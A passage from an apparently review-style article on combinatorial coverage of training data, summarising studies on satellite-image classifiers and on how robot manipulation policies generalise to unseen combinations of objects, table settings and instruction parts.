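*ATTL*, by Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, reports more success with a network that detects planes in satellite pictures. The network trained on pictures from southern California, and its accuracy was 98% on pictures from there and 92.2% on pictures from the north. Of the 67 pairs of label and image property in the northern pictures, eight (12%) were missing from the southern ones. When the network trained on northern pictures and was tested on southern ones, one pair in 60 was missing and accuracy did not drop. Adding 395 northern pictures that contained missing four-way combinations to the southern training data raised accuracy to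 96.5%, compared with 94.9% for 395 random ones. The comparison favours the chosen pictures, though, because the researchers removed the added pictures from the test, which left fewer difficult cases in it.

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) split the test cases from six data sets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong. They then measured how many training combinations each group lacked. The groups differed in almost every comparison, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the data set.

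Group size may explain part of this difference. When a classifier is right 90% of the time, its group of errors is small, and a small group lacks more of the training combinations simply because of its size. Only one comparison showed almost no difference. Its classifier was right 48% of the time, so the two groups were nearly equal in size.

These studies all concern classifiers, not robot policies. In the NIST draft *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) argue that measures of training data are essential because the data in effect program a neural network. But they present their own measures as research tools and leave it to later work to determine which are useful.

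### Changing one thing at a time while collecting demonstrations

A policy might not need every pair if it can combine conditions that it has met separately. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, tested this by comparing ways of collecting demonstrations. With three objects and three table heights, there are nine possible kitchens, and their main strategies would use these:

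| Strategy | Kitchens with demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Complete | all nine |
| L | mug on low, bowl on low, pan on low, mug on medium, mug on high |
| Stair | mug on low, bowl on low, bowl on medium, pan on medium, pan on high |
| Diagonal | mug on low, bowl on medium, pan on high |

L returns to the usual kitchen before changing another factor, while Stair keeps each change and adds the next. The researchers measured effort by the number of factor changes. In Factor World's simulated tasks, with two factors of ten levels each, all three sparse strategies performed nearly as well as Complete, using 20 changes instead of 100. When five factors varied together, only Stair did substantially better than random kitchens.

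Gao and colleagues also used a real robot, with the task of putting a fork in a container. They varied five factors, each with four levels: fork type, fork position, container type, table height and table texture. This gives 160 pairs of levels from different factors. By Kuhn's formula, the one-factor-at-a-time design, L, covers a share (1 + t(v − 1))/vᵗ of all t-way combinations when each factor has v levels. Here that is 7/16 of the pairs, or 70. Gao and colleagues tested the policy on the other 90.

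| Demonstrations in the test kitchen | With earlier robot data | Unseen pairs completed |
|---|---|---|
| L | yes | 59 of 90 |
| L | no | 28 of 90 |
| Usual kitchen only | yes | 22 of 90 |

The policy completed about two thirds of the 90 new pairs, but only when it was trained on both the varied demonstrations and earlier data from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations from other settings. Some of the pairs may not have been entirely new, since BridgeData V2 could contain similar ones.

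The policy succeeded on eight of nine new pairs of fork type and table texture, but on only two of nine new pairs of fork position and table height. Position and height both change the grasping motion, so an unseen pair of them requires a motion the robot has never made. A team with time for a few extra demonstrations should use them to cover pairs like these.

Pretrained vision encoders did not produce the gain that earlier robot data did. The researchers tried two, R3M and VC-1, and kept them frozen while the rest of the policy trained. On a subset of 27 new pairs, the policies with these encoders completed two and none, while the policy with earlier robot data completed 15 and one trained from scratch completed five. The researchers did not report fine-tuning the encoders, so the result applies only to frozen ones. The experiments also predate most current VLAs, and the policies received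 a goal state instead of a written instruction.

In two other kitchens, where several things differed at once, the policy trained on Stair succeeded in 31 of 40 trials and the one trained on L in 24, both with the earlier data. The number of combinations covered cannot explain the gap. Each change in Stair introduces a new level, which forms four new pairs, so 15 changes bring the total to 70 pairs, the same as L. The two also cover equally many three-way combinations. However, every pair in L includes at least one usual level, while Stair also pairs unusual levels with each other. The seven-trial difference could be chance, though Stair also did better in the simulations.

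L and Stair each used 16 kitchen setups, which is enough for an array that covers all 160 pairs of factor values. But any two rows of that array differ in four of the five factors, so collecting the demonstrations would take 60 factor changes instead of Stair's 15. Gao and colleagues did not try this design on the robot.

### Instructions with several parts

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* does test such an array, with the parts of an instruction as its factors. In its main task, a simulated robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons. This gives 64 tasks and 48 pairs of choices, and 16 tasks can cover every pair exactly once. A policy trained on those 16 succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the other 48 tasks. A policy trained on all 64, with the same total number of demonstrations, succeeded in 78.6% overall.

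The researchers explain such results by splitting the gap between training and use into three parts. Let p be the distribution in training and q the distribution in use. An instruction l consists of one part lᵢ, such as the object, and the remaining parts l₋ᵢ. The robot senses z and takes action a. If the policy's error never exceeds M, the gap is at most

M × ( ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖ ),

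where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions and E is an average over the training instructions. The first term is large if some objects are missing from training. The second is large if the objects come with different containers and buttons in use. The third covers changes in what the robot meets and must do under the same instruction.

In each of the three training sets below, every object, container and button appears equally often, so the first term is zero. We can calculate the second term if all 64 tasks are equally common in use.

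| Training tasks | Pairs covered | Second term (maximum 2) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, with no value repeated | 12 of 48 | 1.875 | 0.4% on unseen tasks |
| 16, with every pair | 48 of 48 | 1.5 | 78.2% on unseen tasks |
| All 64 | 48 of 48 | 0 | 78.6% on all tasks |

Going from 4 training tasks to 16 barely lowers the second term but changes the policy a great deal, while going from 16 to 64 removes the term and changes the policy very little. These results are consistent with the inequality, which only sets an upper limit, but the inequality doesn't explain why pairs were enough. The evidence that they were comes from experiments. Among training sets of the same size, policies did better on an unseen task when training had included more of its three pairs, especially with 12 or fewer training tasks.

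Even so, the policy probably did not need every pair. Success on unseen tasks levelled off at about 16 training tasks, which had to include each object, container and button only once. Sixteen tasks chosen at random contain about 33 of the 48 pairs on average. The full set of pairs mattered more when data were scarce. A policy trained on four or six tasks and then given only 16 or 32 more demonstrations improved more when those came from the 16-task array than from randomly chosen tasks.

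The policy trained on four tasks could pick up every object and press every button, but it almost never followed a new combination. Adding one more demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised its success on the other 60 from 0.4% to 54.7%. Those 60 tasks were no longer unseen, but a single demonstration is very little to learn a movement from. The researchers conclude that the policy already had the skills but had not learned to select them from the instruction. The policies that fell back on trained tasks in LIBERO-Goal may have the same problem.

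The policy did much worse in a check with human demonstrations. After training on nine of 27 tasks, it succeeded in 11.7% of trials on those nine and 13.0% on the other 18. These similar rates are little evidence about combining skills, because the policy failed nearly nine times in ten even on its training tasks. The other policies learned from a motion planner's demonstrations in simulation, using a frozen image encoder, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the result carries over to pretrained VLAs.

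Some pairs of factor values matter more than others because the two values together determine the right action. In another task, the instruction named two objects and the container that the second object would need later, and the robot had to put the first object into any other container. The researchers always used 12 training tasks, but varied whether those tasks covered all 12 pairs of first object and reserved container or only nine, six or four. With fewer pairs, the policy succeeded less often on unseen tasks and more often put the first object into the reserved container.

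Showing the policy only the current step of the instruction worked well in the button task, where the steps are independent, and needed fewer combinations in training. It doesn't work when the right action depends on a later step. A policy given only "put away the first object" has no information about which container to leave free, however many demonstrations it was trained on.
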